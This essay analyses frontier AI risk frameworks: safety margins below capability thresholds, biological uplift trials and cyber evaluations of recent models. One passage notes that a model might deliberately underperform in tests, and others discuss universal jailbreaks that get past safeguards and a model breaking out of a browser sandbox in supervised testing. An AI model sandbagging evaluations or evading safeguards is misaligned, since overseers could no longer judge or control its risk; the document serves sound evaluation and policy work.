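Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. Developers may release models in the green zone as usual if they keep monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release until the risk comes down.

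The laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers and found none over a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

The zones help in deciding what to do with a model, but they don't measure its margin. A yellow model could be close to the green zone or the red one, so a model can lose much of its margin without changing colour. The laboratory also found that newer models' safety scores were gradually declining in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between AI systems, although no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

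### The safety margin in the EU Code

In July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires developers who sign up to set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, justify them, and apply them with a safety margin.

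METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, requires the margin to allow for the chance that the model may become more capable after the evaluation and that people may get around the safeguards. The margin must also allow for the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model could do, which METR suggests a developer could estimate from past experience. METR notes that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

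This is a good list, and it's broader than Anthropic's or Google's buffers, which deal mostly with growth between tests. But the template doesn't specify how large the margin should be, only that it should be "appropriate" for each risk. It also uses one word for two kinds of uncertainty. Later improvements and weak testing make it uncertain how far a model is from a threshold, while a safeguard failure gives people access to ability the model already had.

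Another part of the Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. These estimates may be more useful for measuring margins because they express them in months, a familiar unit.

The Code also requires quicker tests between the full assessments, at points the developer chooses and justifies. METR's template suggests running them whenever effective compute doubles. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, they would run about every four months.

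### When the margin is in the safeguards

A company might judge the residual risk equally low for a model with almost no knowledge of nerve agents and for one with a lot of knowledge but filters that stop nearly everyone from getting it. If the filters failed, only the second model would become dangerous.

The second model is no longer below its threshold, so any margin has to come from the filters. An engineer could still calculate a safety factor for them by comparing the effort needed to break them with the effort attackers are likely to make. METR's template suggests a check close to this for models with dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The developer should verify that testers can't find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, in thousands of hours of attempts.

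Suppose that finding a trick to bypass a model's safeguards takes 3,000 hours, and that the most determined group would spend 300 hours looking for one. The safety factor would be 10. But if a hobbyist with a lot of spare time finds the trick and posts it online, everyone else can copy it in a minute. Lift cable failures don't spread this way, so a safety factor for safeguards, unlike one for cables, also depends on how quickly the company notices and fixes a leak.

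In practice, companies judge remaining risk more loosely. Besides comparing its model with rivals', Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before. It also says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. Under either approach, a company could accept more risk as its models become more useful, even if the threshold and the safeguards stay the same.

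### How large a margin has to be

A developer that relies on a model's distance from a threshold can estimate how large that distance should be. This requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which twice the number means twice as much. METR uses such a scale when it measures models by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the models can complete.

Suppose testing puts a model at a task length of M hours. If the testers missed some of its ability, the true level is higher by some factor e, so it is e × M. If task length doubles every d months, then after t months it will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). For the model to remain below the threshold until the next test, the following has to be true:

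threshold ≥ e × 2^(t/d) × M

The factor in front of M is the smallest acceptable safety factor. The value of 2 for e is only an illustration. It would mean that a determined user could get the model to complete tasks twice as long as the testers could. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Shanghai report, cites METR's estimate of about seven months for the doubling time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a more recent figure of roughly four months.

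With e = 2, six months between tests and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2 × 2^1.5, or about 5.7. If the company tests every three months, the factor falls to 3.4.

The threshold could be the example METR's template gives for cyber attacks, a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The table shows the highest test result that would leave a large enough margin below that threshold.

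| Months to next test | Doubling time | Required factor | Highest acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months | 2.7 | 3.0 hours |
| 3 | 4 months | 3.4 | 2.4 hours |
| 6 | 7 months | 3.6 | 2.2 hours |
| 6 | 4 months | 5.7 | 1.4 hours |

Only in the most favourable row of this table is a model that manages three-hour tasks far enough below an eight-hour threshold for the company to say that it will stay under until the next test. In the least favourable row, the company can't say this about any model with a result between 1.4 and 8 hours. Such a model may well be harmless, but Anthropic's old rule of treating it as though it had already crossed the threshold makes sense here.

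The same formula can give the margin in months. If a model's measured level is one hour and e is 2, its true level is two hours, which is two doublings below the eight-hour threshold. At four months per doubling, the company has a margin of eight months.

These figures also help in judging Anthropic's 2024 decision to extend the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six. With a four-month doubling time, this raises the required factor by about 70%. Better testing could compensate by missing less of what the model can do, but e would have to fall from 2 to about 1.2, or to about 1.5 with a seven-month doubling time. The longer interval may have been worthwhile if the tests got much better. But Anthropic removed its numerical buffer in the same revision, even though a longer interval calls for a larger buffer.

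Vague thresholds also reduce the margin. In versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic considered a model to be below its AI research thresholds if it couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. This was a sensible early checkpoint, but the range spans two doublings in task length. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model that can just do the 2-hour tasks is eight months behind one that can do the 8-hour tasks.

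### What the formula leaves out

The four-month doubling time describes how quickly new models improve on old ones, not how quickly an existing model improves. If a company fully tests every new model before anyone uses it, its margin only has to cover growth from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which will usually be slower. The four-month figure is more appropriate if the company updates a model between full tests or gives its own staff new models before testing them.

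The right value of e also varies by subject. Google points out that outsiders may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk, so its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does. That's reasonable, and it suggests an e close to 1 for AI research and a higher one for weapons and hacking. But e could be almost anything if a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

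Task length also doesn't directly measure harm. An attack that takes an expert eight hours isn't necessarily twice as destructive as one that takes four. Like xAI's limit on answered queries, the 50% success rate in METR's example doesn't account for attackers who keep trying. A model that completes an eight-hour attack one time in ten would fall below the threshold, but would probably succeed at least once in ten independent attempts.

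Finally, the tests have to include tasks that the model fails. If the longest task takes a person ten hours and the model completes every task, testers know only that its level is at least ten hours, so they have no specific figure to multiply in the formula.

### Why a benchmark score won't do

Most tests of dangerous capabilities give a percentage, and dividing one percentage by another doesn't produce a safety factor. If a company sets its threshold at 90% on a biology exam and its model scores 45%, the model doesn't necessarily have half the dangerous ability that the threshold represents, so the scores don't establish a safety factor of two.

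But the score depends on which questions the examiners chose. Say the exam has 100 questions and they add another 100 that are easy for the model. It now gets 145 out of 200, or 73%, and the safety factor has fallen to about 1.2, even though the model hasn't changed. A task length of four hours also depends to some extent on the choice of tasks, but adding a lot of easy ones shouldn't change it much.

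The formula also makes no sense for percentage scores, which can't keep doubling because they stop at 100%. If the required factor is 5.7, a model would have to score below 18% even if the threshold were 100%. A model that scored 20% would therefore fail the requirement on any exam, even if it was harmless.

Equal increases in a score don't take equal amounts of time. Models might take two years to improve from 10% to 20% and then go from 40% to 80% in a few months, because many of the questions depend on the same skill. A model that solves 60% of Meta's simple hacking puzzles is 15 points below the threshold for further tests, and closing that gap could take a year of progress or one software update.

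A developer could deal with some of these problems by giving the same exam to a series of models and tracking how fast their scores rise. It could then forecast when a model will reach 90%, but it still wouldn't know whether the danger begins there. METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

The difficulty is greatest for biological and chemical weapons. METR's template defines that threshold by reference to three of the models that companies released with added protections in 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It treats any model with similar scores as having reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with real people, shows otherwise. This works as a cautious rule for deciding when to add protections, but it can't be the basis for a margin, because the developers of those three models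 didn't know whether the models had crossed the threshold.

### Numbers and expert judgement

Neither Google's current framework nor version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy states its margin as a number, so neither gives a range of error. Without that range, a reader can't tell whether the margin is larger than the uncertainty in the tests. A model measured at half the threshold is well below it if the tests are accurate to within 10%, but could be above it if they are off by a factor of three.

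As with estimates of risk, developers argue that expert judgement is the best method available for now. They have a point about false precision. The 5.7 in the example above depends heavily on a guess about what testers miss, and if e were 4 instead of 2, the answer would be 11.3. Publishing such a figure in a system card would make a company's margin look much better understood than it is. Experts can also consider evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as one very worrying suggestion from a model that scores poorly.

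Expert judgement can be specific. Someone who can judge that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold must have some idea of how far away it is and how quickly it's approaching. METR's template has blanks for the dates by which the developer sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current highest tier. The developer then explains its reasoning and what could make the forecast wrong.

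Other people can check forecasts like these against what happens. If a company keeps giving its models only a 10% chance of crossing a threshold by a given date, and the models keep crossing sooner, its margins are too thin and its experts are overconfident. Engineers developed their safety factors in a similar way, relying on judgement at first and changing the numbers when things broke.

Anthropic already required something similar in version 2.1, where staff had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise a model's test results before the next full round of tests. The company aimed to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. If it published them alongside the eventual results, readers could see how well its experts judge a margin.

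## Ruling out a dangerous capability: the chemical and biological evidence

A developer can say how far a model is below a threshold only if its tests show what the model can do. This is hardest to show for chemical and biological weapons, where testers have to infer the model's abilities from exam questions, harmless laboratory work and specialists' opinions.

### Shown, ruled out and not ruled out

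Tests for a dangerous capability can end in three ways. Testers may show that the model has the capability, for instance by finding that people can complete a task with the model's help that similar people can't complete without it. They may rule the capability out with a stated level of confidence. Or they may do neither, in which case the accurate conclusion is that they couldn't rule it out.

Readers of a press release can easily confuse these findings. A company that ran no tests could truthfully say it found no evidence of dangerous help, so that statement doesn't rule anything out. If a company says it couldn't rule out a capability, its model may still lack it, because the tests may have been too easy or too small to rule it out.

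Safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards or a halt when a developer shows that a model has reached a capability threshold. A developer that rules the capability out can release the model without those safeguards. When the evidence is inconclusive, developers have mostly treated the model as if it had reached the threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required and as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.1.

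This is a good rule, because if developers waited for proof of danger, they could avoid adding filters by testing badly. But once the filters are on, a company has less reason to find out whether the model was dangerous without them. In its September 2026 summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it's difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes its threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic had first added protections because of this uncertainty sixteen months earlier.

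### What each kind of test can establish

Knowledge tests are the cheapest tests to run. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind a refusal test in Meta's framework, describes two. GPQA has about 105 graduate-level biology questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine, and Humanity's Last Exam has hundreds of biology and medicine questions near the limit of what experts can answer. A low score is good evidence that a model can't help much, if the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, since many people who would pass a graduate biology exam couldn't make a weapon.

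The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed its 322 troubleshooting questions. Each question presents an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

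Those scores are impressive but also a bit strange, because the virologists who got 22% do experiments for a living and the models that beat them have never done one. So the VCT can't be measuring everything a person needs in order to grow a virus, and a score of 60% doesn't make a model almost three times as good a virologist as the experts.

The VCT was still useful for ruling out danger as long as models did worse on it than experts. Companies could rely on this argument until recently, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, according to a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial (METR, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Models still get many VCT questions wrong, but a developer can no longer use the test to argue that any expert would be more helpful than its model.

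Agentic tests give a model tools and a longer task. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores between 0.79 and 1.00 for several Claude models on long virology tasks, which leaves little room for higher scores. On a harder task, predicting what biological sequences do, Mythos Preview's average beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology but didn't consistently match the 90th.

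These tests are more realistic than an exam, but they still end before the laboratory work begins. A beginner can start with a good protocol from a model and still ruin the experiment by contaminating the cells. Success on one part of a task also doesn't guarantee success on the next. For example, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 was better than the larger Claude Opus 5 at one exercise in predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

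In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge how much it would help someone with bad intentions. They can find dangers that nobody thought to put in an exam. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that a chatbot had volunteered steps he hadn't asked about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

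Expert red-teamers are poor stand-ins for novices because they can tell good advice from bad. There's usually no comparison group either, so they have to guess what they would have achieved without the model. Their judgement is more useful for assessing whether a model could replace an expert, which novices aren't qualified to do.

Only an uplift trial directly measures the help that most chemical and biological thresholds describe.

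### Trials with people

Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

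*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares this trial with others since 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The largest, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a real laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result |
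|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Biological, AI and web against web only | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts in three groups | Mixed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plans | 2.53 times with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
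| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift |

A ratio like 2.53 could be a rise from 4 points out of 100 to 10, which still leaves a useless plan, or from 35 to 89, which might leave a good one. In groups this small, one unusually able participant can also shift the average a lot.

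Recent models have helped people a great deal with work on a computer and much less with work in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can check the answers. If so, trials with novices could underestimate the danger from people with a basic technical background, who are the focus of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

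Two trials with 2026 models also tested written work. In a trial of virology protocols, people made an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. That's a big improvement, but a protocol with four critical failures won't work until somebody finds and fixes them.

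The other trial is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, had 20 people plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used its new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The company says the sample was small, there was a significant outlier and the study isn't statistically significant. It then says it can only conclude that neither model gives novices material help.

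That doesn't follow from the comparison. Ten people per group are too few to detect even a large difference. If two out of ten had succeeded with one model and six out of ten with the other, the difference wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. And since everyone had an AI model, the trial can't show how much either model helped, and both might have helped a lot. If all 20 plans were hopeless, their poor quality would be some evidence for Reflection's conclusion, but the difference between the groups would not.

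### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted, but no teacher and no written protocol.

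The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its article *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

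The AI group did look better at smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after they knew how few people had succeeded. But it uses much more of the data, and a modest benefit is probably the best guess from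 this trial.

### What a null result leaves open

The statistics are simplest when nobody succeeds. Suppose ten people attempt a task with a model's help and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten independent failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that testers can't exclude at 95% confidence, they set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

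Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that would let 26% of people succeed. The next table gives the same limit for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts, all of which fail | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 77 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's laboratory trial in 2025 had eight participants. Even if all eight had used the model and failed, the true success rate could still have been almost one in three. These limits assume the attempts are independent. If one person fails ten times with the same approach, the ten failures provide little more information than one.

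In the earlier example of 20 groups a year, the new model gave each group a 1 in 100 chance of making a weapon. Ruling out a success rate that high takes about 300 failures in a row. Testers can't get that many people to attempt a realistic weapon task, so they use easier tasks and compare two sets of participants.

Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Their main result is therefore compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the upper end of the interval would mean a rate of about 17% with AI.

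It isn't obvious whether a ratio of 2.6 would be dangerous. If twenty groups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per year, they would carry out one successful attack every 50 years on average. If the upper end of this trial's range applied to real weapons, which is a big assumption, they would carry out one every 19 years. Many people would consider that a disaster, and the largest trial so far couldn't rule out a ratio that high.

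The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to tell those apart. But the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A simple calculation suggests it would have needed more than 400 people per group for the 90% chance the researchers originally wanted.

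But a fivefold increase is well outside the interval, so the trial did rule out an effect that large, at least for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions. This result would have been reassuring if a company had announced beforehand that it would worry about a fivefold increase, but it would have settled nothing if the company had named a doubling. Developers' thresholds are so vague that nobody can say which effect a trial has to exclude.

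Some sceptics think that even real help from AI with individual tasks matters little. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that making a weapon requires a long sequence of steps, most of them physical. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps would complete all seven less than 1% of the time. Olvera argues that AI helps substantially with preliminary research and planning but much less with the rest, so the overall odds stay extremely low.

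The arithmetic is right if AI helps with only one or two steps. Making one of the seven steps certain would raise the overall chance of success from 0.8% to 1.6%. But small gains at every step multiply. If AI made each step 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance per step would rise from 50% to 71%, and the chance of completing all seven would rise to about 9%, nearly twelve times as high as before.

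The trial gives no sign of such a build-up. The statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly lower than its estimate for a typical single task. Still, AI users were ahead at nearly every step, so the sceptical argument depends on those small leads being due to chance or disappearing in the parts of weapon-making that the trial left out.

### Did the participants get the most out of the models?

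Any finding that a model doesn't help is open to the objection that participants didn't draw out its full capabilities (under-elicitation). Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI. Of those with access to it, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the most useful thing to show the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model.

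The participants may well have missed much of the help the models could give. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the VCT, while the latest models working alone score at least 55%. Part of that gap could be because the novices used older models, but they may also have ignored correct answers or failed to ask for them. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model properly, and METR adds that other people may build tools in that time that make the model more useful.

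Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used AI more did better at growing cells. They suggest that effective use may take prompting skills that the participants didn't have, and they caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models also contributed to the problem by often giving participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The analysts concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge wasn't the only thing holding novices back.

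How long the result stays valid depends on why the novices failed. If they failed mainly because they lacked a feel for laboratory work, better models won't help much until they can teach it. But if the models gave them bad advice, every improvement in accuracy removes part of the obstacle. Developers in late 2026 therefore can't get much reassurance from a trial of models from mid-2025, especially as newer models do much better on written protocols.

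The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, and participants didn't have to hide what they were doing. So the absolute success rate is a poor guide to how many would-be attackers could make a weapon. It is still unclear whether AI would make a larger difference to people with more time and skill than these participants had.

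### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before this trial had started. The *System card* (2025) covers the planning trial, red-teaming, long virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give the kind of help that required AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, so it released the model with them.

OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its users. The company had no definite proof that the agent would help a novice make a weapon, but added its protections for High biological capability as a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, results like the VCT scores influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards.

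Participants in Hong's trial that summer could use several models, including Opus 4, so the trial is the closest check on Anthropic's decision. The result surprised most of the experts who had forecast it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. The danger was probably smaller than the benchmark scores had suggested. But the trial didn't rule out a harmful level of help, so Anthropic's precaution still looks reasonable.

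In September 2026, Anthropic made two separate findings for Claude Opus 5.5. One was to treat the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, because Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" in the same way. This does not establish that Opus 5.5 has the capability. Anthropic's continued assumption of the worst about CB-1 is sensible as long as the question remains open.

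Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 doesn't cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, mainly because expert red-teamers found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic says these weaknesses prevent the model from replacing scarce human experts.

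The weakness in generating ideas is the strongest of these reasons, because CB-2 is about replacing a top specialist. The model's reliance on abstracts could partly be a failure of elicitation, since a well-funded team could give it the full papers and tell it to read them. A team with several recent PhDs might also catch some of the errors that users without the right expertise missed, although catching them might require the specialist the team lacks.

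Opus 5.5 also seems close to CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed that model below CB-2, but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on automated tests, and Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.1. By Anthropic's own account, Opus 5.5 is therefore probably at least as capable in this area as Mythos 5.

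These weaknesses have persisted across several models. *CB Threat Models*, another set of notes on Mythos Preview, lists over-engineered designs, difficulty telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and trouble with truly novel approaches. This may be a real limit of current models, but Anthropic doesn't say how much better a model's ideas would have to be to cross CB-2. For AI research, by contrast, it expects a model that could replace its research staff to score about 85% on an internal test. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%.

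Anthropic hasn't ruled out CB-2 in the strict sense, because it doesn't state how confident it is. As a partial precaution, it gives Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than CB-1 requires. These safeguards also restrict some research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

The conclusion about Opus 5.5 also affects smaller models. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 below CB-2 largely because they are less capable than models it had already placed there. For Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated chemical and biological tests. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but if the red-teamers misjudged the larger models, the assessments of the smaller ones could also be wrong.

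### What critics want to see, and how developers reply

Outsiders can judge these findings only if developers publish their results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mostly described tests without giving the results. He much preferred Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, which ran to about 150 pages but withheld the results of several tests. Human trials were rarer still. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven developers listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic.

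A company has good reason not to publish the questions that a weapons expert considers important or the model's best answers, because both would help people who want to build weapons. But it could safely publish the number of participants, the control group's score and the uncertainty in the result. It could also say before the trial what result would change its decision.

According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the red-teamers' alarming transcripts by saying that the chatbots' answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, although they acknowledge continuing risks and say they are strengthening their safeguards. SFist also notes that experts still think an attack would take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

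The argument about public information is weak. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there's a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The computer-based study with 57 novices supports him, because the information was just as public for its control group, which had the internet but was still far less accurate.

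The companies' claim that the answers don't enable real harm is more plausible, and the laboratory trial is the best evidence for it. But the trial is too small and too old to establish the claim for their current models. When the companies added safeguards in 2025, they could no longer rule out that their models would help someone cause real harm, so it is inconsistent for them to treat the transcripts as harmless just because the information is public.

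Developers also usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the laboratory trial ran for eight weeks and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well.

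The same account proposes that independent teams run large trials of several models at once, about twice a year, and that developers use benchmarks in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still track real uplift. A company could release a model in the meantime and tighten its safeguards if a trial found dangerous uplift. This wouldn't be enough for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company couldn't change the safeguards on copies people already had.

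## Residual risk after safeguards: the cyber evidence

When a company treats a model as having reached a capability threshold, it has to argue that its safeguards will stop attackers from getting the model's help, stop thieves from copying the model, and stop the model from attacking anything on its own. This is because it can no longer argue that the model is unable to help with an attack.

Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that grades AI companies on safety, described this change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). Until May 2025, the companies said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all relying on safeguards to keep their most powerful models from helping extremists make biological weapons.

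Safeguards that are good enough for one model may not be for the next. In the earlier example, safeguards that stopped nine in ten groups kept the added risk to 0.018 biological attacks a year. If a new model adds five times as much to each group's chances, the same safeguards leave an added risk of 0.09 attacks a year. The company would have to stop 98% of the groups to bring the added risk back down to 0.018.

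### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI raised the cyber risk level it assigned to its models twice in 2026. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had given a model that rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

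OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in cyber, while Anthropic was still unsure about its biology threshold for known weapons after sixteen months. Cyber capabilities are easier to test because testers can let a model attack real software in a lab and see whether the attack works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the designation. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model has to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered a different one, and used that instead.

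OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra ran its own code on the target in 31.5% of attempts. During these attempts, it found and used two flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra widely used software to attack. They supervised it for safety but couldn't give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the compartment that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

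Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Under a strict reading of OpenAI's definition of the next level up, Astra could have stayed at High. The first part of the definition requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the company's experts tested one browser and one operating system. The results better fit the second part, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets when the model is given only a general goal. OpenAI was right not to wait for more evidence, because a company that insists on proof for every word of a definition will add its protections late.

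### What the UK's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

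AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older version had never done. Since both versions have the same name, a company that reports a margin for a model needs to specify which version it tested.

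The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways, because it has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and it set out to build harder ranges.

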